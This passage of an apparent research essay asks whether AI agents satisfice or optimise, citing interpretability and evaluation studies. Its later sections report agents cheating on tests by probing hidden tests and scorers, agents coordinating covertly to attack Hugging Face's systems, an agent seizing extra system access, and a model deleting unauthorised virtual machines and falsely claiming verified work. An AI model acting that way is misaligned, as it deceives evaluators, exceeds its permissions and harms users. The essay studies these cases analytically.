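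One possible cause is that models perform worse on long texts in general. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model added the right value to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the past answers contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. They called this further drop self-conditioning. Larger models were at least as prone to it, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

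Agents show a related habit when they use software tools. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made in 69.8 per cent of coding tasks. When a blocker was added that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, the model still proposed repeats in 71.3 per cent of tasks, although it could gain nothing from them. Training the model to prefer the actions that had later got it out of its own loops reduced this to 13.6 per cent. *World Model Science* (2026) also reports that agents' errors cluster in time, and that an agent can go on making sensible individual moves after its overall position has gone wrong. GPT-4o mini did this in the run where it kept feeding A correctly.

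None of these experiments used the *BioBlue* tasks. Self-conditioning makes further mistakes more likely, but a wrong sum can be too high or too low, so the effect alone doesn't predict that consumption will keep rising.

### An experiment to separate the two

In *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, Pihlakas (2025) proposed several tests that could settle the question. One is to show the model only the current state, which is all it needs to choose well. Others are to shorten the record of its actions or to insert a runaway into a record that had none. Sinha and colleagues' method suggests a further test, which is to rewrite the record while leaving the current state alone. For example, if B is 200 above its target when the model has to choose its next amount, the test would change the record but keep B at 200 above.

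| Record the model sees | If it is maximising consumption | If it is copying its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| The true one, with rising amounts | Consumes more | Consumes more |
| None | Consumes a lot | Consumes nothing |
| One edited to show zeros | Consumes a lot | Consumes nothing |
| One edited to show falling amounts | Consumes more | Consumes a little less than last time |

The version with no record is the easiest to run but the hardest to interpret. Pihlakas pointed out that a model might infer from the high level alone that the level has been growing out of control, and keep increasing it. A model might also start maximising only after a long and confusing record, so removing the record would remove the cause. The version with falling amounts avoids both problems, because the record stays long and the two explanations predict changes in opposite directions.

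The researchers also disagree about reasoning models. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspected that these models might be especially prone to drift, because they go over the same task repeatedly and have had more reinforcement learning. If copying causes the drift, Sinha and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes. In their test of how many additions a model could do in a single turn, GPT-5 with reasoning managed more than 2100 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Running the two-level task on reasoning models would be an easy way to find out who is right.

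### Feedback that does raise the score

The models in *BioBlue* carried on while their rewards collapsed. A language model can also do harm by responding successfully to feedback, as Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues described in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one of their examples, an agent tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter uses the engagement on its earlier posts to write more provocative versions. Engagement rises, but the posts also become more toxic.

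The model's weights stay fixed in such a loop. The optimisation pressure comes from repeated writing, scoring and rewriting, so the number of rounds plays the same role as the number of draws in best-of-n. A model that had never written a toxic post in a single attempt might still write one after ten rounds, and a test of first drafts alone would miss it.

This is ordinary overshoot, and it is better evidence of optimising than the *BioBlue* runs because the measure goes up. However, much of the optimising comes from the loop. The instruction is to increase engagement, with no target level, and whoever runs the loop sets the number of rounds. To test whether the model itself stops once a result is good enough, researchers could ask for posts that do at least as well as the account's average, let the model end the process itself, and see whether it keeps revising a post that already meets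 that level.

### Mistakes that scatter

A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether language models fail as misdirected optimisers or by acting erratically. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

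Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more their errors were due to variance. Difficult questions take longer, which might explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning had clearly higher incoherence, though they were about as accurate on average as the shorter ones.

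In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Allowing more reasoning reduced incoherence a little, as did combining the answers from several attempts. Averaging ten independent attempts divides the variance by ten and leaves the bias unchanged, so a system built from many attempts can be much more consistent than the model it uses.

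Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser moved step by step towards the lowest point of a valley that was much steeper in one direction than in the other, and the networks learned to predict each step as text. Incoherence grew with the number of steps. As the networks became larger, they improved faster at heading for the right point on average than at doing so reliably, so variance came to account for most of the remaining error. Even a network trained only on an optimiser's steps may not behave as a dependable optimiser.

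*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Whether the measure supports this depends on what counts as inconsistent. For the software repairs, the paper measures error with unit tests, small programs that each check one part of the repair. Suppose a model passes a particular test with probability p, where a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

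1. The average squared distance from a pass is 1 − p, because each failure is 1 away and each pass is 0 away.
2. The average score is p, so bias² is (1 − p)².
3. The variance is p(1 − p), and the two parts add up to 1 − p as they should.
4. Error-incoherence is therefore p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

With a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate. Suppose a model uses the same exploit in one attempt out of ten and fails because of it, but works honestly and passes in the other nine. Its incoherence is 0.9, although all its failures have the same cause. If it used the exploit in nine attempts out of ten, its incoherence would be 0.1.

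The same holds for the choosers in the example where one option in 1000 is an exploit. If only picking an exploit counts as a failure, best-of-1000 has an incoherence of 0.37, because it picks an exploit 63 per cent of the time. The satisficer with a threshold of 2 has an incoherence of 0.987, and so does an optimiser that draws only 13 options. The measure distinguishes choosers that fail often from those that fail rarely, but not a satisficer from an optimiser with a small budget.

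Comparisons at equal accuracy are more informative. Suppose one model always passes the first of two unit tests and always fails the second, while another model passes each test half the time. Both models pass half the tests on average, but the first model has an incoherence of 0 and the second has 0.5. The finding about longer attempts at the same task comes from a comparison at equal accuracy, so it is the strongest evidence in the paper that extended work makes models less consistent.

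Such inconsistency counts against the view that a trained model has a fixed goal and searches thoroughly enough to find nearly the same best option every time. It doesn't show that the model satisfices. A satisficer's choices may vary between attempts, but they should all be acceptable by its own standard, and they won't vary at all if it always considers its options in the same order. A model that loses track halfway through a calculation also gives varied answers, without having any standard or stopping rule.

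Longer reasoning is equally ambiguous as evidence of satisficing. A satisficer keeps searching when it has found nothing acceptable, so its longest searches would come on the hardest questions, where its answers are least reliable. A confused model would also reason longest on the questions where its answers are least reliable.

### Settling on a partner too early

Some models stop exploring before they have enough information to choose well, which at first sight resembles satisficing. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model to pass arithmetic questions to one of two partners. One partner answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but the model was not given these rates. In each of 50 rounds, it received a record of how often it had used each partner and how well each had done, then chose between them.

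The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, with 30 runs each. All three usually settled on one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it almost to the end, and in many runs it was the worse partner. UCB, a standard exploration method, did much better. It adds a bonus to each partner's success rate, and the bonus is larger the less often it has tried that partner, so it keeps checking the neglected one until the evidence is good enough.

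Choosing the worse partner throughout yields 25 correct answers on average instead of 30. The better partner is hard to identify, because even after 25 questions to each, the worse one would be ahead by luck about a fifth of the time. A model may therefore end up with the wrong partner through bad luck, but it could have checked the other one again.

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 50 per cent might well behave like this. Both partners are about good enough, so it would keep whichever it tried first unless that partner had a bad start. But an optimiser that doesn't explore produces the same pattern. Suppose it tries each partner once, then always picks the one with the higher success rate so far. There is a 20 per cent chance that the better partner gets its only question wrong and the worse one gets its question right (0.4 × 0.5). The better partner's rate then stays at zero while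 the other's can never fall to zero, so the optimiser never goes back. There is a 30 per cent chance of the opposite result, which fixes the choice on the better partner. Half of all runs are therefore settled after two rounds, even though this optimiser has no aspiration level.

Copying would also produce this pattern, since a model that copies its earlier choices would pick the same partner a sixth time after seeing five such choices in its record. Changing the record could distinguish the three explanations.

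| Record shown to the model | Satisficer with a level of 50% | Optimiser that doesn't explore | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 60%, B at 80% | Stays with A | Switches to B | Stays with A |
| A at 20%, B at 10% | Looks again at B | Stays with A | Stays with A |

In larger experiments, where several agents worked on shared problems, Choi and colleagues explicitly told the models to balance exploring and exploiting. The models often did worse than if they had picked partners at random. If the models stopped early only because their aspiration level was low, an instruction to keep looking should have helped. It didn't, which hints at poor exploration, though the models may also have followed the instruction badly.

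Pihlakas and colleagues compared their findings with similar ones from Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), who studied language models choosing between options with unknown pay-offs and playing noughts and crosses. The models explored too little, tended to repeat whichever action was most frequent in their record, and often failed to act on what they knew. The last failure is hard to reconcile with satisficing, because a satisficer acts on its judgement of what is good enough. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more and choose better. If further training removes the tendency to stop early, developers shouldn't rely on it for safety, because they have good reason to train it away.

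A gambling experiment comes closer to testing aspiration levels, because the models could choose their own. In simulated slot-machine games, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) found that models went bankrupt much more often when they could set their own target winnings and bet sizes. They also chased losses, as some human gamblers do. A target should limit how long a player stays in the game, but only if it is modest. In a fair game with one-dollar bets, a player who starts with $100 and stops at $150 goes broke a third of the time. A player who stops at $200 goes broke half the time, and one who never stops will eventually lose everything. High targets are even riskier on slot machines, which pay less than fair odds. Because the models could choose both the target and the bets, the increase in bankruptcies can't be attributed to the targets alone.

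An agent that stops working may not have chosen to stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes agents as running in a loop of reasoning, calling tools and reading the results until the task is complete or the surrounding software ends the loop. Common limits include a maximum number of turns, a time limit, a cap on retries and a budget. Without an effective limit, the loop can continue indefinitely. An agent that stops after 30 turns may have judged its work good enough or reached a 30-turn limit. To tell which, researchers need runs in which the agent could have continued and the instructions state what would be enough.

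## Signs of search inside trained networks

A system's behaviour often doesn't show whether it searched or why it stopped, so some researchers look for the search process inside the network. A network that searches should represent possible actions and evaluate them before it takes one. Satisficers and optimisers both do this, and differ only in whether they stop once an option meets a threshold or compare options to find the best one.

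Evidence that a network plans towards a goal therefore fits both satisficing and optimising. But some definitions of search in this research exclude satisficing. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A network that took the first workable plan would not meet this definition, although Simon would have said that it searched.

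### Reading a network and changing it

As a network runs, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict something from these numbers, such as where a program will move ten steps later. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information, but the network may not be using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's later outputs, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

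Researchers therefore also intervene by changing some activations, letting the network finish its calculation and checking whether the output changes as expected. Because any large change can disrupt a network, they compare the result with the effect of similar changes made elsewhere or at random.

### Look-ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally uses a hand-written algorithm to search through moves, with a neural network to guide it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the algorithm. The network has 109 million weights and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. Even without the algorithm, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

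Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. The researchers changed one detail of the board, then copied activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time. Copying the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the largest effect of any other square averaged only 0.55.

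A probe also identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. So the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and reported evidence that it considers several sequences of moves. This doesn't show that the network compares those sequences, because a satisficer also considers several options if the first ones aren't acceptable.

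Chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do, and the researchers chose puzzles likely to require it. The network had also learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's explicit search, so its training rewarded it for agreeing with an optimiser.

A network may also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles that the network gets wrong and argues that learned priors, the network's habitual preferences for certain moves, override the look-ahead. If that is right, finding a search routine in a network isn't enough to predict what it will do.

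### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Solving the puzzle earns 10 points, each box placed on a target earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. Researchers have mostly studied a design called DRC, which passes information repeatedly through the same layers before each move. It has no built-in model of the game or planning algorithm.

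Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next enter it and which way it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers then edited the representations the probes had identified, in levels with a short route and a long one. With these edits, the agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30 per cent for random edits of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent of trials, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random edits.

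These results show that the agent forms plans and follows them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists of selected examples. In one, the agent plans a direct route, drops it when it turns out to be blocked, and plans a longer one. This suggests that the network registers whether a route works, but it wouldn't need to rate how good the route is, because Simon's satisfactory-or-unsatisfactory pay-off would be enough.

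### What the network does with extra time

When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, its plans became more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six such steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, though the benefit fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Extra time should help an optimiser, but it should also help a satisficer that has been running out of time. The agent does seem to have been short of time, because in levels that it solved only with the extra steps, without them it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

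Sometimes the agent gains time to think by walking in a circle without touching a box. Its plan is worse at the start of such a circle than at comparable moments elsewhere, with F1 scores of 51 and 68 per cent respectively. A plan that perfectly predicted the later moves would score 100 per cent. Giving the agent six extra thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent therefore seems to delay when its plan is poor, as a satisficer would while waiting for an acceptable one.

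An optimiser would also delay if a better plan were worth more than the 0.1 points lost per step. The researchers trained new versions of the agent that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. When the penalty for standing still was 0.05 points per step, the agent stood still more often and walked in circles less, but the total time it spent on the two hardly changed. A fixed requirement for the plan would explain this. But an optimiser might not change much either, because saving 0.05 points per step matters little when solving the puzzle earns 10.

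### The first route to connect

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They had found no sign that it held two plans at once, and a probe for a plan's value had failed. A later study by many of the same researchers found competing routes by examining the activations and weights directly.

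Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, sorted the network's 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square typically means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

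1. It marks possible pushes next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target.
3. If a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another route grow.
4. If two directions compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The last step is comparing options, which the chess studies did not show. In a level with two equally good routes, the network's representation of one soon suppressed its representation of the other, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the weights connecting them.

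However, the network compares the strength of the activations, which isn't the same as the reward. The researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both routes drawn to within two squares of the target. It chose the longer one, although the six extra steps reduced the reward by 0.6 points. When they left three squares to fill on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. They concluded that the network prefers a route it can finish drawing soon to a short one.

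Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of a mesa-optimiser, the learned optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues had predicted. In some ways it looks more like Simon's satisficer. Once a route reaches the target, the network strengthens it and deletes the others without comparing their lengths. It usually finds the shortest route because routes grow at about the same speed and the shortest tends to connect first. An observer who saw only the agent's moves could easily think it was comparing lengths.

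The match with a satisficer isn't exact either. When both routes reached the target, the network used the stronger one, and the learned weights make some directions stronger than others. The researchers also found stopping signals at walls, boxes and targets, but these keep a route from growing too far and don't measure how good the whole plan is. The nearest thing to an aspiration level in this network is the requirement that a route connect, which can't be raised or lowered as the seller's price can.

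Four other networks of the same design developed similar channels, and most showed the same suppression between directions. But the researchers observed the choice of the longer route in only one level, with a starting state that they set by hand. They also could not explain how the agent switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan. The network has 1.29 million weights, about a ten-thousandth as many as a 14-billion-weight language model. A network of another design might learn a different method.

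The two studies also illustrate why a failed probe is weak evidence that a network does not compare options. The earlier probes found a plan because the researchers had trained them to predict future moves, but did not reveal the competition between routes.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes prepares a rhyme before writing a line of verse, instead of looking for one only at the end. They trained a second network to express the model's activations as features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and many represent a recognisable concept.

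One prompt gave the model a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for a word they chose, and the model ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases.

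The model had two options ready before it wrote the line, and the planned word shaped the words leading up to it. The experiment doesn't show how the model chose between them. It may have compared the two and selected "rabbit", or the mention of a carrot may simply have activated "rabbit" more strongly. The researchers' software also made part of the choice outside the network by taking the most probable token at every step, which it would do whatever process had produced the probabilities.

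Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later work suggests such planning varies between models. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They count a model as planning only if a representation of a future word causes the model to write both that word and text that leads up to it.

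In the simplest test, models predict the next word after "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" when the planned word required it. Switching off the features for the planned word made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely in cases where a model had failed to produce it.

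The Qwen-3 models did much less planning in rhyming couplets. Given 985 opening lines, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it in advance, but the planned word seldom influenced the words before it. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models using simpler methods and reports planning circuits similar to those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also reports that steering a model's activations could change the rhyme it produced or its answer to a question.

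None of this work tests whether a model picks its best candidate or the first suitable one. A model can pass the a/an test by planning a single word, without considering alternatives. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and Hanna and Ameisen analysed features only in models with up to 14 billion weights, so frontier models may plan differently.

### When reasoning models stop thinking

A reasoning model writes a marker to end its working before it gives its answer. At each step the network gives this marker a probability, as it does any other token. This probability serves as a stopping signal, but it could depend on the quality of the answer, the likely benefit of more thinking, or just the usual length of such working.

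Models often keep reasoning after they have reached an answer. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) describes a test that inserts the end-of-reasoning marker after a sentence to make the model answer early. The answers often stop changing well before the model would have finished on its own. A satisficer with a low aspiration level would have stopped sooner. The extra reasoning might be checking, like the capped paperclip maker's recounts, or it might be habit.

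Training can shorten a model's reasoning without reducing its accuracy. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), a variant of GRPO cut a small model's average response on one benchmark from 4882 tokens to 2915, while its accuracy rose from 83.2 to 84.8 per cent. Much of the original reasoning was therefore unnecessary, but this doesn't show that the model already had a stopping threshold.

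Most of the thresholds in this research come from the researchers. *ThinkBrake* (2025) compares the end marker with the most probable alternative at the end of each sentence, and stops the model when

log(p_continue/p_stop) ≤ τ

If the most likely way to continue has a probability of 0.5 and the marker has 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.51. The model then stops if the researchers set τ at 1 and continues if they set it at 0.25. Similarly, *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) adds a component to a frozen model. The component estimates a probability of stopping and ends the reasoning when this exceeds a fitted threshold, so the combined system's stopping rule is in the added component.

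*ESTAR* (2026) treats the decision to stop reasoning as an optimal stopping problem, like the one Simon solved for his seller. Stopping early is safe if the model would give the same answer after finishing its reasoning, so a rule can stop the model when the answer probably won't change, without needing an aspiration level. The paper notes that this probability is implicit in the network's activations and that researchers can't observe it directly.

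The closest thing to a natural stopping signal appears in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026), which studies a model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. The researchers measured how similar each list was to the one representing the end marker, where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. The similarity typically stayed below 0.2 during the reasoning and rose sharply near the answer. A satisficer might produce this jump when its answer became good enough, but so might any model that had finished its calculation. The researchers chose the similarity cut-off themselves and described their checks of it as preliminary.

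None of these studies found an aspiration level inside a network. Researchers could look for one by giving a model a draft answer and a stated requirement, then independently varying whether the draft meets the requirement and whether more work could improve it.

| Draft answer | Satisficer | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the requirement, no room for improvement | Stops | Stops |
| Meets the requirement, easy to improve | Stops | Continues |
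| Falls short, no room for improvement | Continues | Stops once it recognises this |

If the model behaved like a satisficer, researchers could look for activations that track the draft's quality. They would then have to show that raising these activations past a certain point makes the model stop working on the draft, even when it could easily improve it.

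## What frontier agents do in evaluations and in use

Frontier agents, the most capable models working with software tools, can spend days on a single task. Developers and outside evaluators publish reports on how these agents behave, but few evaluators test whether an agent stops once it has done enough. Most test whether the agent can complete a task, and score each attempt as a pass or a fail.

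### Cheating on pass/fail tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026).

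METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It passes twice without cheating, passes six times by cheating, and fails twice. Its success rate is 20 per cent if the evaluator counts the cheating attempts as failures, 50 per cent if they are excluded, and 80 per cent if they count as passes. The same choice greatly changes GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

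| Treatment of cheating attempts | Success rate in the made-up example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 2 of 4 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 8 of 10 | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, so METR must have marked every attempt at those tasks as cheating. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's real abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

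A satisficer will also tend to cheat on a pass/fail task when honest passes are rare, so none of this shows that GPT-5.6 Sol is an optimiser. Cheating may also be less work, which would suit an agent that does only what it needs to pass.

METR did not report how often the model cheated on tasks it could reliably do honestly, or whether it ever replaced a working honest solution with a cheat. It warned that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even a precise rate would depend on the test as well as the model.

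Cheating was common before GPT-5.6 Sol. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-made summary of a METR report, says that agents cheated in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. This figure excludes runs in which agents cheated and still failed. The summary also describes an agent that cheated to get an answer, then widened the confidence interval to make the answer look plausible. This suggests the agent was aiming to have its answer accepted, but both a satisficer and an optimiser could have that aim.

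### What the agents at Hugging Face were looking for

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

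The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

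Wijk and colleagues took the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. They had AI agents read the written reasoning and tag every motive in it.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
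| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was primarily about the scorer, whereas OpenAI described the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because most agents had both motives and the investigators often found it hard to tell which came first.

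Fortune (2026) reports a similar account from Hugging Face's side. Adrien Carreira, who works there, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, somewhat cautiously.

Many of the agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. One that became a main coordinator hoped to find the records of earlier agents, and reasoned that even failed attempts might contain something new. A careful optimiser would have compared this long shot with other uses of its time. The coordinator seems instead to have been following a habit of trying whatever is left, which a persistent model might well have learned in training.

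### Whether they went on after they had enough

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and one of them later confirmed that the result matched a real flag. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent that submitted it would have received a perfect score, but many of them kept working for days instead.

They did so because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine their transcripts and reject the flag for having been obtained by the wrong route. They had nothing acceptable yet by their own standard, and a satisficer in that position keeps searching. The incident therefore doesn't show agents continuing past a result they considered good enough.

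The tasks that led agents to the message board support this reading. Across many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the people who made ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 per cent can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

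(0.93/198)/(0.07/700) ≈ 47

Agents that could pass honestly seem mostly not to have cheated. But a pass was the highest score available, so cheating would have gained them nothing, whether they were satisficing or optimising.

OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up, and that they were more likely to join the board the more reasoning they were allowed. This fits both satisficing and optimising, because a satisficer also uses up its budget when it finds nothing good enough, as will always happen on an impossible task.

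One agent's reasoning came closer to revealing a stopping rule. The agent was about to submit the flag and was considering an additional, riskier trick. It put the evidence for the flag method at over 90 per cent. It decided against the trick, which it thought could help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin the submission in more than 20 per cent.

An optimiser would also have refused a gain of 5 points for a risk of 20, so settling for 90 per cent doesn't show that the agent was satisficing. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling an agent that a 90 per cent chance of passing is enough, then offering it a safe way to reach 95. Only an optimiser would take the extra 5 points before submitting.

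The incident can't provide that evidence, because most of the important agents never got as far as choosing what to submit. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended the runs.

### Agents that gave up their own score

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, so that others could learn from the result. This would be odd behaviour for a system that aimed only to pass its own task, whether it satisficed or optimised.

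Many agents volunteered partly because they expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway for having seen the flag too early. One with a large budget left reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", so it had little to lose by making the sacrifice. Other volunteers came under pressure from agents that had taken on the job of recruiting.

Agents also shared discoveries that could not help them. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. Its later review of the training records found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels even when that tool was switched off, behaviour that training then reinforced. An agent with a learned habit of collaborating might help others without calculating what it would gain.

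The same review found that agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specific timestamp on a practice social media site. The interface had no way to set the timestamp, so the agent took control of more of the system than the task had given it, changed the timestamp, and received a positive reward.

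The timestamp had one correct value, so the agent could not have been trying to do better than the task required. It could not meet the requirement by the permitted route. If OpenAI's training compares attempts with one another, as group-relative methods do, a lone success on such a task is reinforced most strongly. Pass-or-fail tasks that are impossible by permitted means can therefore teach an agent to go beyond what it is permitted to do without teaching it to aim for more than a pass.

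### A score with no pass mark

Money is a better test because an agent can always earn more. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017, and the previous best was $5,478, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a blogger's summary. The model also colluded on prices, deceived others and made false claims.

This misconduct fits an optimiser better than anything in the ExploitGym runs, since no pass mark explains it. But the benchmark ranks models by profit, so a model that stopped at a satisfactory profit would be doing the task badly. Researchers could test the model's own tendency by asking it to earn $5,000 and watching what it did after reaching that sum. A satisficer might collude to reach the target, but it would have no reason to continue afterwards.

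### Doing more than the user asked, and less

In ordinary use, the measure of success is often whether the user accepts the work. OpenAI covers coding tasks of this kind in the system card, or safety report, it published with GPT-5.6. It found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had requested, though it described the absolute rates as low.

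Forkast picks out two cases from the card. In one, a user authorised the model to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers on shared hardware). The model couldn't find machines with those names, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. Unsaved work may have been lost. In the other, the model changed a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although it had not.

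The same aim could explain why the model did too much in the first case and too little in the second. In both, it made the task look finished when it could not, or did not, do what the user wanted. In the clean-up, it stopped after deleting three machines. A model trying to delete as much as possible would have continued. A satisficer with the crude target "three machines deleted" would have stopped there, and so might an optimiser trying to complete the instruction as literally as it could.

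The false claim about the equation looks like satisficing, since the model seems to have done the least that would pass. But an optimiser could also make such a claim if it wanted the user's approval and gained nothing from work the user wouldn't check. Researchers could test for the difference by varying how closely the user checks. An agent that did just enough to pass at each level would be responding to the user's standard, while one that verified the equation even when nobody looked would have a higher standard of its own.

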